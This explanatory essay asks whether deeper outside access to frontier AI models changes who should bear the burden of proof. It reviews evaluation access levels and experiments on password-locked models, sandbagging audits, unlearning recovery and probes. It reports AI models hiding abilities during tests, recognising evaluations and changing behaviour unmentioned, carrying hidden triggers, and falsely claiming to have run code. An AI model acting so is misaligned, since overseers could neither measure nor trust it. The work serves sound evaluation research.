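# Would deeper outside access to frontier AI models remove the case for placing the burden of proof on developers?

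## Why would unequal information be a reason to put the burden on developers?

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a handful of companies build them. These companies and several governments worry about a fairly short list of dangerous capabilities, including helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, and operating outside human control. Several developers have published safety policies built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must restrict the model or give it stronger safeguards. Someone therefore has to determine whether a given model has reached a threshold. This may be the developer or an outside evaluator, meaning a government body or independent organisation that tests models it did not build.

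Measuring a model's abilities is hard because the score depends on how the model is tested. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can break into 50 out of 100 test computers. One tester types in a plain request, the model often refuses, and it gets into 5. Another gives the same model a place to run code and lets it retry after failures, and it gets into 30. A third trains it further on worked examples of break-ins, which also makes it refuse less, and it gets into 60. All three are doing elicitation, which means trying to get a model to show the most it can do on a task through prompts, tools or further training. The scores of 5 and 30 are examples of under-elicitation, because the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. They are also false negatives, because they fall below the threshold even though the model has the dangerous capability.

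When a model fails at a task, such as breaking into a computer, that is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success would be, because a different tester, or the same one with better tools or more time, might have got it to succeed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what someone would have to establish before treating failure as inability. A red team, people whose job is to think like attackers, lists the ways a model could bring about a disaster and designs simpler tasks that any of those ways would require. The model has to fail these tasks even after further training aimed at passing them, and there has to be good reason to think that such training reliably brings out abilities. The model also has to stay incapable while people use and modify it. Finally, the red team has to be about as inventive as the people who will later try to misuse the model.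 This last condition is difficult to defend, because a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding, the software that people wrap around a model to extend what it can do.

So a clean result usually leaves some doubt behind.

### Three burdens under one name

People who argue about the "burden of proof" in AI often confuse three separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to provide evidence. A developer that carries it has to run tests and submit the results; otherwise, it can wait until someone else finds evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Lawyers tie it closely to how much certainty a decision requires, which *Economics of Evidence and Proof* explains can range from a preponderance of the evidence to "beyond a reasonable doubt". The cost burden is the duty to pay for the tests.

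The burden of production, the burden of persuasion and the cost of testing can fall on different parties. A government body could run every test itself, bill the developer, and still allow release whenever the results are inconclusive. The state would then bear both burdens, while the developer would only pay for the tests.

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show that the burdens of production and persuasion are logically independent. In their example, a videotape shows whether a defendant was careless. Both sides have the tape and know what is on it, but the court does not. If everyone expects the defendant to lose when no tape appears, a careful defendant will always play it, so the court can infer from a missing tape that the defendant was careless. The inference holds whether the court demands 1 percent certainty or 99. Hay and Spier use "burden of proof"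 for production alone. They add that a court which gathered all the evidence itself would have no such burden to assign, though it would still need a rule about how sure to be. A government body that does its own testing is in much the same position.

### The asymmetry argument

The asymmetry argument holds that developers should carry the burden because they hold the information and control the tests. It has four premises:

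1. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else does.
2. The developer controls when outsiders test the model and which version they get.
3. The developer can produce evidence about the model more cheaply than others can.
4. Without a burden, the developer gains from not looking.

Unequal information is a straightforward reason to assign the burden of production to one party. The party that has the evidence, or can get it at lower cost, should have to produce it, and its failure to do so should count against it.

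If developers can measure the risks of their models most cheaply, they should do the work, but a regulator could reimburse them. The argument for making them pay therefore also depends on the idea that whoever creates a risk should pay to have it measured.

The step from unequal information to the burden of persuasion is the weakest. The idea is that a developer that decides what outsiders may see is partly responsible for the doubt that remains and should not benefit from it. This seems right, but it applies only to doubt that the developer could have cleared up. There must be some other reason to hold doubt against the developer if no amount of access could clear it up.

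### Cheaper evidence

The best formal support for premise 3 is the rest of Hay and Spier's model. In it, whoever carries the burden presents evidence only when the evidence helps, and the other side stays quiet. The average cost of putting the burden on a party is therefore the probability that the facts favour that party, times that party's cost of showing it. A court that wants to save money picks the smaller of the two products. Carried over to AI, let *p* be the probability that a model is above a capability threshold, *E* an outside evaluator's cost of showing that it is, and *D* the developer's cost of showing that it is not. The developer should carry the burden of production when

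*p* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

If one model in ten exceeds the risk threshold, the burden of proof shifts to the developer only when the outside evaluator's costs are more than nine times the developer's. The developer's cost advantage has to exceed the nine-to-one odds that a model is below the threshold.

Courts do shift the burden of proof because of unequal access to information. Hay and Spier point to the American tax court, where the taxpayer has to produce the evidence even though the government brings the claim, because the taxpayer has better access to the records. A right to demand the other side's files doesn't remove this advantage, because the party demanding them can't tell which files contain nothing useful and has to pay to search those too.

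This model has limits as a guide to AI policy. It minimises the cost of presenting evidence but leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which is most of what people fear about AI. It also assumes that both sides already know what the evidence contains, which contradicts premise 1. *D* may not be small either, because showing that an AI model lacks an ability takes much more work than showing that it has one, even for its developer.

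### Gaining from not looking

The other premises draw most on the work of the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who studied makers of chemicals and drugs. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. She partly blamed the courts, whose rules made it rational for manufacturers not to find out whether their products were harmful. To sue, victims needed scientific research linking the product to their illness, and a manufacturer that did no research left them without that evidence. A manufacturer that tested carefully risked producing the evidence for them, and only some courts protected firms whose testing had been as good as the science of the day allowed.

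Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) adds that firms have little financial reason to test, even without the threat of lawsuits, because testing is expensive and buyers can't easily check a firm's safety claims. The results are also lopsided. Healthy rats rule out only a few kinds of harm in one setting, whereas tumours in rats are bad news however uncertain it is that the result applies to people. Capability tests on AI models are lopsided in the same way.

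The 2004 article also distinguishes two advantages that premise 1 tends to blur together. A firm may have superior information, with the results already in its files, or only superior access, meaning that it knows where to look and could look more cheaply, but hasn't. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because a right to read a developer's documents would give outsiders the information the developer already has, but not the results of tests it never ran.

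The nearest parallel to control over testing (premise 2) is in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024), which describes corporations that postpone or reduce their legal responsibility by controlling the research that would establish it. AI developers are, if anything, better placed to do this, because anyone can buy a solvent and test it, but nobody outside the developer can test a model until the developer releases it or grants access.

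Wagner's remedy is milder than most of the AI proposals that resemble it. In the 1997 article, a manufacturer that skipped basic testing would face a presumption that its product caused the harm, once the victim had shown exposure and a serious injury that the product might plausibly have caused. If the manufacturer had done the basic tests, the burden would return to the victim. A manufacturer that tested comprehensively, published the results and found little risk would be immune from suit, even if later research proved the product harmful. The burden is meant to get manufacturers to test. Applied to AI, this approach would give developers the burden of production and the cost burden, but they would bear the burden of persuasion only until they had tested.

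A company's failure to test a product is also weak evidence that the product is harmful. Merrell Dow did very little to check the long-term safety of its drug Bendectin, and early verdicts went against the company. Later research found that the probability that Bendectin caused birth defects was between low and zero.

Economists disagree about whether the burden changes behaviour in the way Wagner hopes. In Hay and Spier's model, it has no effect on how careful the defendant is, provided the legal standard of care is efficient. Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the *other* party does most to improve that conduct. Taken at face value, this favours putting the burden on the regulator, but it may not apply here because it concerns litigation over how someone behaved, while a capability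 test measures what a product can do. Hay and Spier also assume that the evidence already exists, whereas Wagner worries that nobody will create it.

### The argument in AI policy

In AI, the argument began largely as a complaint about testing. In *Shifting the burden of proof*, Wasil (2023) objected that some evaluators treat a model as safe unless the evaluation team finds evidence of danger, and called this a dangerous precedent. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post from March 2026, accuses the organisations that run such tests of completely reversing the burden of proof.

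The constructive version is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the developer writes the case, an independent party usually reviews it, and a regulator or the company's board decides. The system is assumed to be unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, so the developer bears the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. One reason the paper gives for this approach is a version of premise 3, that it uses developers' expertise and resources. The paper's sample case also allows for under-elicitation by including a margin for a year's improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and the developer has to write a new case once progress has used up that margin.

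Critics of safety cases say they create false confidence, because the author wants a particular answer and reviewers may not notice what the author left out. Clymer and colleagues propose that an outside red team write a "risk case" against the system, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's safety case. This would split the burden of production between the two sides but leave the burden of persuasion on the developer.

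### Severity is a separate argument

Many people argue for putting the burden on developers without relying on unequal information. *Affirmative safety* (2024) asks developers to show that their risks stay below limits set by a regulator, and it argues mainly from the scale of the possible harm and from practice in other dangerous industries. Reactor designers in the United States, for instance, have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and people can find that requirement sensible without believing that the designers are hiding anything.

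Let *p* now be the probability, after all the testing, that a model is dangerous. Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *B* the benefit lost by holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is better in expectation when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, a remaining risk of about 0.1 percent is enough to justify holding the model back. This formula doesn't depend on who holds the information, so a regulator that knew everything the developer knew would still have to decide what to do about *p*, and the severity argument would apply as before.

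### Would a duty to prove safety be a ban?

The usual objection is that nobody knows how to prove a large AI model safe, so requiring developers to prove it would in effect ban these models. A milder objection is that developers would have to produce thousands of pages of compliance paperwork, which only the largest companies could afford.

Most advocates reply that they are asking for evidence that the risk is tolerable, not proof that it is zero. *Affirmative safety* gives a sample limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, and Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe over the period of deployment. Some advocates do ask for literal proof, however. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* calls for companies to prove "beyond a shadow of doubt" that their work will not kill everyone, and the objection seems to succeed against that demand.

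A numerical risk limit can also amount to a ban if the number is small enough. In Buhl and colleagues' sample case, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people is unacceptable. It is hard to see how capability tests could show that a system meets that limit, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator that set the limit there today would be banning such systems, whichever side had to provide the evidence.

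## What can an outside evaluator do at each level of access?

The doubt that remains after a capability test depends partly on what the tester could do to the model. In the earlier example of the 100 test computers, the testers who got into 5 and then 30 only had to send the model text and run the commands it wrote. The tester who got into 60 had to train the model, which an outside evaluator can do only if the developer allows it.

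Researchers describe access with terms from software testing. Black-box access lets an evaluator only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access gives an evaluator full access to the model's internal values and lets them modify and retrain it. Grey-box access covers everything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts testing techniques by the access they require. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work to describe the access that testers of dangerous capabilities might request.

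### Black-box access

A black-box tester can reword a request, put worked examples in the prompt, or tell the model to plan before it acts. They can also connect the model to agent software, which runs the model's commands on a computer, sends back the results and prompts the model for the next step until it finishes or the budget runs out.

They can also repeat a request. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If a model breaks into a particular computer in 5 percent of attempts, 20 independent attempts have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. Whether one success in 20 attempts should count as a success depends on the threat. A hacker can often keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked, but someone who gets 20 different sets of instructions for growing a pathogen may not know which one is right.

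Developers can make black-box access much more informative by adding a few extras. One is a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A refusal and an inability to do the task both score zero, so a tester who has only the ordinary model must first get past its refusals, and the score then depends on how good the tester is at that.

A developer may also let the tester switch off the safety filters, which are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model writes. Switching them off lets the tester measure what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way past the filters, rather than the product that customers will use. A tester who can't switch them off may not know whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it.

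It also helps to see the model's reasoning, which many models write out before they answer and developers often hide. Suppose a model fails to break into a computer. Its reasoning may show that it refused, that it had a good plan but the test computer was misconfigured, or that it could not work out what to do. Only the last is evidence of inability. But written reasoning can leave things out. According to a forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who looked inside Anthropic's Claude Mythos found that it recognised tests and changed its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning.

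Charnock and colleagues class all these extras as black-box access because the tester still works only with inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes visible reasoning as grey-box access and helpful-only models as "outside-the-box" access, a category for resources beyond the model itself. An evaluation reported as "black-box" could therefore be a test of the public product with every safeguard on or a test of a helpful-only model with its reasoning visible, and a low score is much more informative in the second case.

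Black-box testing cannot cover every input, so testers have to guess which prompts matter. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Testers usually assume that their prompts resemble the ones people will really send. If a tester draws 3,000 requests at random from real use and none produces a dangerous answer, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such requests would. But people who want to misuse a model search for a request that works rather than picking requests at random.

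Some behaviour also appears only in circumstances that a tester is unlikely to think of. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their replies. One model, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers then tried ten kinds of attack that needed no access to the models' internals, but these produced the bad behaviour no more often than they did in models without the hidden behaviour.

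### Reading output probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it chooses a token. A black-box tester sees only the chosen token. Some grey-box arrangements also let the tester see the probabilities, which can make a test more precise.

Take a test of 100 short-answer questions, each of which the model answers correctly half the time. Its true score is 50 percent. If the tester collects one answer per question, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

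√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. About one run in seven would give a score below 45 percent. If the capability threshold were 45 percent, each of those runs would be a false negative caused by nothing but luck.

The tester could ask each question *K* times and average the results, which divides the error by the square root of *K*. Reducing the error to 1 percentage point takes 25 answers per question, or 2,500 in all. A tester who can read the probabilities needs only 100 queries, one per question. Because the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 on every question, the average is exactly 50 percent, with no sampling error.

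In real tests, the choice of questions is a second source of error. It is absent from the example because every question there is equally hard. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case where the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With 100 questions, the total error is again 5 points, and reading the model's answer probabilities reduces it to about 2.9. Only adding questions can reduce the remaining error. Miller also warns against making a model less random just to get steadier scores, because this can change the score or make it depend more on which questions the tester chose.

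Probabilities can also reveal rare answers. If a model gives a dangerous short answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who takes 100 samples will miss it 99 percent of the time, but one who can look up that answer's probability will see it at once.

However, this technique works only when the model answers immediately. When the model reasons first, Miller recommends repeated sampling. Frontier models usually reason first, and breaking into a computer may take hundreds of steps, so there is no single probability to read. Reading probabilities also doesn't correct for under-elicitation. If a poor prompt hides half of a model's ability, the tester will still underestimate that ability, however precise the measurement is.

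### Fine-tuning access

Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator train the model further on the evaluator's own data. In the simplest version, each example pairs a request with a good answer. For each example, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds) to make that answer more probable. The evaluator then runs the capability test on tasks that weren't in the training data.

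Scores can rise for several reasons. The model may stop refusing. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. The model also learns what kind of answer the test requires, and it may begin to use knowledge that ordinary prompts didn't bring out.

If the model still fails after further training, that is better evidence of inability than failure after prompting alone. The tester no longer has to find the right words, because the training does much of the searching. Training also works against deliberate underperformance, since it pushes the model towards correct answers. That is why Clymer and colleagues made further training one of their conditions.

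The result is still only an estimate of the model's upper limit. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding training settings that work, and an outside evaluator who picks poor ones could conclude that a capable model is harmless. The developer's interface may also reject harmful training examples, which the evaluator needs when testing for a harmful ability. Charnock and colleagues therefore specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning.

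A tester can also make the opposite error, mistaking an ability that fine-tuning taught the model for one it already had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain why this is hard to detect in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can get the same score before fine-tuning, and both can improve afterward, so the scores don't show whether the tester revealed the ability or taught it.

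Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much the model had to absorb from the training data. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how surprising it finds the correct answer, measured in bits. From this the tester subtracts the average surprise that the fully trained model shows on new examples, and then adds up the differences:

absorbed information = sum over all examples of (surprise before training on the example − average surprise of the final model)

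Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, and their surprise falls from 1 bit per answer to 0.1 bits. The first model gets there after 20 examples, so it absorbs 20 × 0.9 = 18 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples and absorbs about 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, while the second had to learn most of it. Most real cases will be less clear, and no obvious number of bits separates revealing an existing ability from teaching a new one.

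Kane and colleagues take a more practical approach and make learning harder. They train only a small, random share of the weights that fine-tuning would normally adjust, then compare how well the model learns different behaviours. They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with downloadable weights that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5 percent of the adjustable weights on examples of this behaviour had 64 percent of the effect of training all of them. The same method had no effect for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that earlier researchers had looked for in this model and not found. The difference between the behaviours disappeared when Kane and colleagues trained all the adjustable weights. They studied bad habits in fairly small models, so it isn't clear that the method would work for dangerous abilities in frontier models, and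 they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

Whether the model already had an ability or the evaluator taught it matters more when customers can't train the model themselves. If they can fine-tune it or download its weights, an ability that someone can add cheaply is dangerous whether or not the model already had it. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, a high score produced by the evaluator's training is a false alarm, and the developer has good reason to object.

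Researchers disagree on what to call this kind of access. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues class its simpler form as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues put it outside the box, and Kane and colleagues call fine-tuning through a developer's interface "black-box". Grey-box seems the best label for the simpler form, because the tester can change the model but can't see inside it.

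### White-box access

White-box access covers a model's internal values, including its weights, activations and gradients. The weights stay the same from one request to the next unless someone retrains the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every request. A gradient measures how much a result would change if one of these numbers changed slightly. If raising a value by 0.01 raises the probability of a particular answer by 0.002, the gradient is 0.2.

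An evaluator with access to a model's activations can use probes, small programs meant to read a particular fact from the model's internal values. To build a lie detector, for example, the evaluator collects honest and dishonest replies, records the activations behind each reply, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart.

Probes can provide some evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from outputs alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for pandering. If no probe could tell from the model's activations whether the user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. This result will probably be rare, though, because a capable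 model's activations usually encode what the user has just said. Finding that information also wouldn't show that the model panders.

Probes may also help detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. A model that detects a test may behave differently. Asking the model directly is a poor method because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question itself may trigger this awareness. A probe can check for it without asking anything. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness makes white-box access necessary for outside evaluators.

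A probe that detects the type of lie it was trained on may miss others, so an evaluator who relied on it could overlook a kind of deception that nobody had thought to include in the training. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four language models with downloadable weights. With the most data and access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On new types of lie, they averaged 0.67.

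Testers with white-box access can also change activations while the model is running, which helps them tell whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour or only coincides with it. If a probe finds a pattern that seems to mean "this is a test", they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. They can also search for internal states that lead to dangerous behaviour, which is sometimes easier than searching for a prompt that does. If the model still behaves well, that is more reassuring than a pass on prompt-based tests alone. Bad behaviour is harder to interpret, because perhaps no real prompt would put the model in that state.

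Gradients make these searches faster because they show which changes are likely to help, while a black-box tester has to guess and check. Outsiders can get some of this benefit without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models in 2023, by using white-box methods on openly available models and then trying the attacks on the private ones.

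The remaining addition is the freedom to choose the training objective, which is what the training rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for matching example answers, so the tester needs good examples. For a dangerous task, nobody may have a worked solution, or it may be unwise to write one down. With a custom objective, the tester can instead reward the model for succeeding, such as by getting into the test computer by any route. This can lead the model to methods the tester wouldn't have thought of, but it also increases the risk of teaching a new ability.

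Most ambitiously, evaluators with white-box access hope to understand a model's computations well enough to predict its behaviour on whole classes of inputs. This would partly solve the problem that they can't test every prompt. Casper and colleagues called scaling up this kind of analysis an open challenge in 2024. Few outsiders have been able to try any of these methods on a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a model whose weights were private. That may be changing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals.

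### Information about the model

An evaluator could have full control of a model and still know little about how the developer built it or what the developer's own tests found. Casper and colleagues call access to this information outside-the-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension and divide it into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures.

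Internal test results are probably the most useful for detecting under-elicitation. If the developer's team got the model into 55 of the 100 test computers and the outside evaluator managed only 30, the evaluator knows the model can do better than 30. The developer may state only whether its findings agree with the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. If the developer shares full reports and transcripts, the evaluator can also check whether the developer's own tests were any good.

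Access to the training data helps evaluators interpret a test score. If the developer removed most of the virology papers, a poor result on virology questions is easier to believe. If the test questions were in the training data, a good result may only show that the model memorised the answers.

Deployment settings include the standing instructions that the developer gives the model and the tools it can use. An evaluator who knows them can tell whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because the developer had instructed it to decline. The developer's code and training settings save the evaluator from having to work out from scratch how to fine-tune the model.

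The developer's files can't include results from tests the developer never ran, and evaluators often can't verify what they receive. Access to the model can help with both problems, because evaluators can run new tests and repeat some of the old ones.

### Access levels and trade-offs

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They designed the levels to match three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely. Each level includes everything in the one before it. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training.

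| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box access before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only model, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model samples its answers, the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, custom training objectives, full access to the filters |
| Information | Standing instructions, broad topics in the training data, details of safety measures, brief statements about internal tests | Tool and sampling settings, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Detailed contents of the training data, design of the agent software, full internal reports and transcripts |
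| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The access levels don't exactly match the black-, grey- and white-box categories. Charnock and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box access, but AL2 doesn't include one. An evaluator at AL2 could retrain a model but couldn't use a probe to check whether the model recognised the test.

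Charnock and colleagues also claim that model access, information and time don't appear to substitute for one another. Their main example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A black-box tester would struggle to find one even with all the training data and a full description of how the model should behave. More time wouldn't necessarily help either. Evaluators who get deeper access also usually need extra time to use it.

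They suggest, however, that output probabilities or better information could partly make up for a short testing period. The 100-question example supports this for short-answer tests, where reading probabilities can replace thousands of samples, but it gives no reason to think the same holds for long agent tasks.

Goyal and colleagues measured trade-offs of this kind and found that they depend on what the auditor wants to know. When auditors estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries helped considerably, but deeper access barely helped because the outputs already contained the necessary information. When auditors tried to catch a developer that secretly reported the model's answer to a different input, those who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many queries they made. They improved only when they could see more of the model's internal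 values.

Lie detection fell between these two. Probes with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no activations. Probes with both 3,000 transcripts and a layer of activations scored 0.98. For one of the four models, extra transcripts could make up for the missing activations. So "not substitutable" is too strong as a general rule, although it seems right for some of the most important problems, such as checking whether a developer is passing on the model's real answers. Goyal and colleagues didn't test for dangerous capabilities, and they varied the number of queries and the size of the probe instead of information and time.

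Deciding which level of access a model needs is also difficult. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might suit minor updates and models that pose little risk, and that AL3 might suit large jumps in capability or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results. But the evaluator is often trying to find out whether a model poses little risk, and a developer that underestimated that risk would also choose too low a level. If regulators made release depend on a capability test, every model tested would meet the last criterion for AL3.

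Most outside testing still falls far short of that. Charnock, Williams and colleagues reported in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) that outside evaluators had typically tested checkpoints through an interface, in some cases with a helpful-only model. That is AL1 model access at best, and many evaluators have had far less than 20 business days to use it.

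## How much more do evaluators find with deeper access?

Measuring how much a limited test misses requires knowing what the model can actually do, and nobody knows that for a real frontier model. Researchers therefore train an existing model to hide an ability or a habit, then see what testers with different kinds of access can recover. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and used models much weaker than today's best, so the exact scores matter less than the differences between methods.

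### Unlocking a hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. One coding model with 7 billion weights wrote code as well as it could when given the password, but otherwise imitated a model with 1 billion weights. A tester who doesn't know the password sees a weak model. The researchers also built password-locked models for maths problems, multiple-choice questions and explanations of mistakes in code.

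Fine-tuning on a little data usually brought the hidden ability back. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one branch of maths also unlocked the others, even when each branch had its own password.

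The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, no matter how many examples it was trained on. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions of such tests. The problem gets worse as models improve, because once a model surpasses everyone who could demonstrate a task, testers have no good examples to train it on.

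A tester with no good examples can still use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding. This method recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse on maths, where the model was imitating one so weak that it gave few correct answers to reward. In one version, the researchers sampled 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If a model got only one answer in 10,000 right, it would produce a correct answer about once in 16 rounds, and the rest of the training would reinforce mistakes.

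These experiments can't show how far clever prompting would have got, because the researchers made no special effort to build models that resisted it.

### Prompting and fine-tuning against a model built to deceive

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did make that effort in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran the experiment with researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI. A red team built five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

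Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, hid what they could do. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, imitated its 8-billion-weight relative on nearly everything. Oak hid only its skill at capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find a secret string in a test computer system. The "password" that unlocked this skill was two-space indentation in the list of available tools. With the usual four spaces, Oak did badly.

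The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages partway through its reasoning. Yew was the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a big model with strangely poor results.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin flips would get two and a half right on average. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90 percent for every honest model. It put the probability at 25 percent for Cedar, which was sandbagging, and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

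Most of those judgments rested on prompting. The team had expected the right prompt to raise a sandbagger's score sharply, but honest models improved just as much, sometimes after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than Yew. The team correctly flagged Oak after prompting raised its puzzle score by 8 points, but many of its other flags were wrong.

The team then had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained four of the five models, each time on one correct solution from a stronger model, and looked for large gains. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25 to 96 percent. It also cleared Maple. But it ran out of time before training Yew or training any model on the capture-the-flag puzzles. Training on other tasks did not raise Oak's puzzle score, so the team wrongly cleared Oak too. The final result was two out of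 five.

That result understates how well fine-tuning worked. The blue team had to tell sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation, which a tester checking a capability threshold doesn't need to do. Training on a single example of the right task brought both sandbaggers up to their full ability, though Taylor and colleagues tried this on Oak only after the game. A tester who did this to every model would have avoided the false negatives without knowing which models were sandbagging.

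Fine-tuning can make evaluations less accurate, though. Training on one puzzle solution raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13, so the training did more than unlock hidden ability. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the blue team took this as a sign that it had been hiding its ability.

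The training also had to match the task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered nothing, although Taylor and colleagues note that it had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025). They suspect that the earlier training data were closer to the test questions. Outside evaluators usually get no deeper access than a helpful-only model, which has had its refusals removed in much the same way. A helpful-only Cedar would probably still have looked like a weak model.

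### Knowledge that a developer tried to remove

Tests can also miss an ability that no one meant to hide. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. A low score afterwards could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that it is harder to reach.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Checkpoints saved during unlearning, plus one model from earlier work, gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the unlearned knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. They measured recovery with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25 percent.

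The original model scored 70 percent. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26 percent, and the best prompt attack raised the score only to 28 percent. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that unlearning had removed almost all of the targeted knowledge, but the best attack on the model's internals raised the score to 66 percent.

Fine-tuning was the most effective attack, and it used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. Although some of the training texts were biology papers, the attack probably uncovered knowledge the model already had. With six of the eight methods, one training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points, which seems far too little training to teach that much biology. The only method that kept the score low, at 36 percent in the worst case, had left the model barely able to write fluently.

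The comparison may even overstate how well black-box testing works, since two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to find their prompts, which a black-box tester couldn't do.

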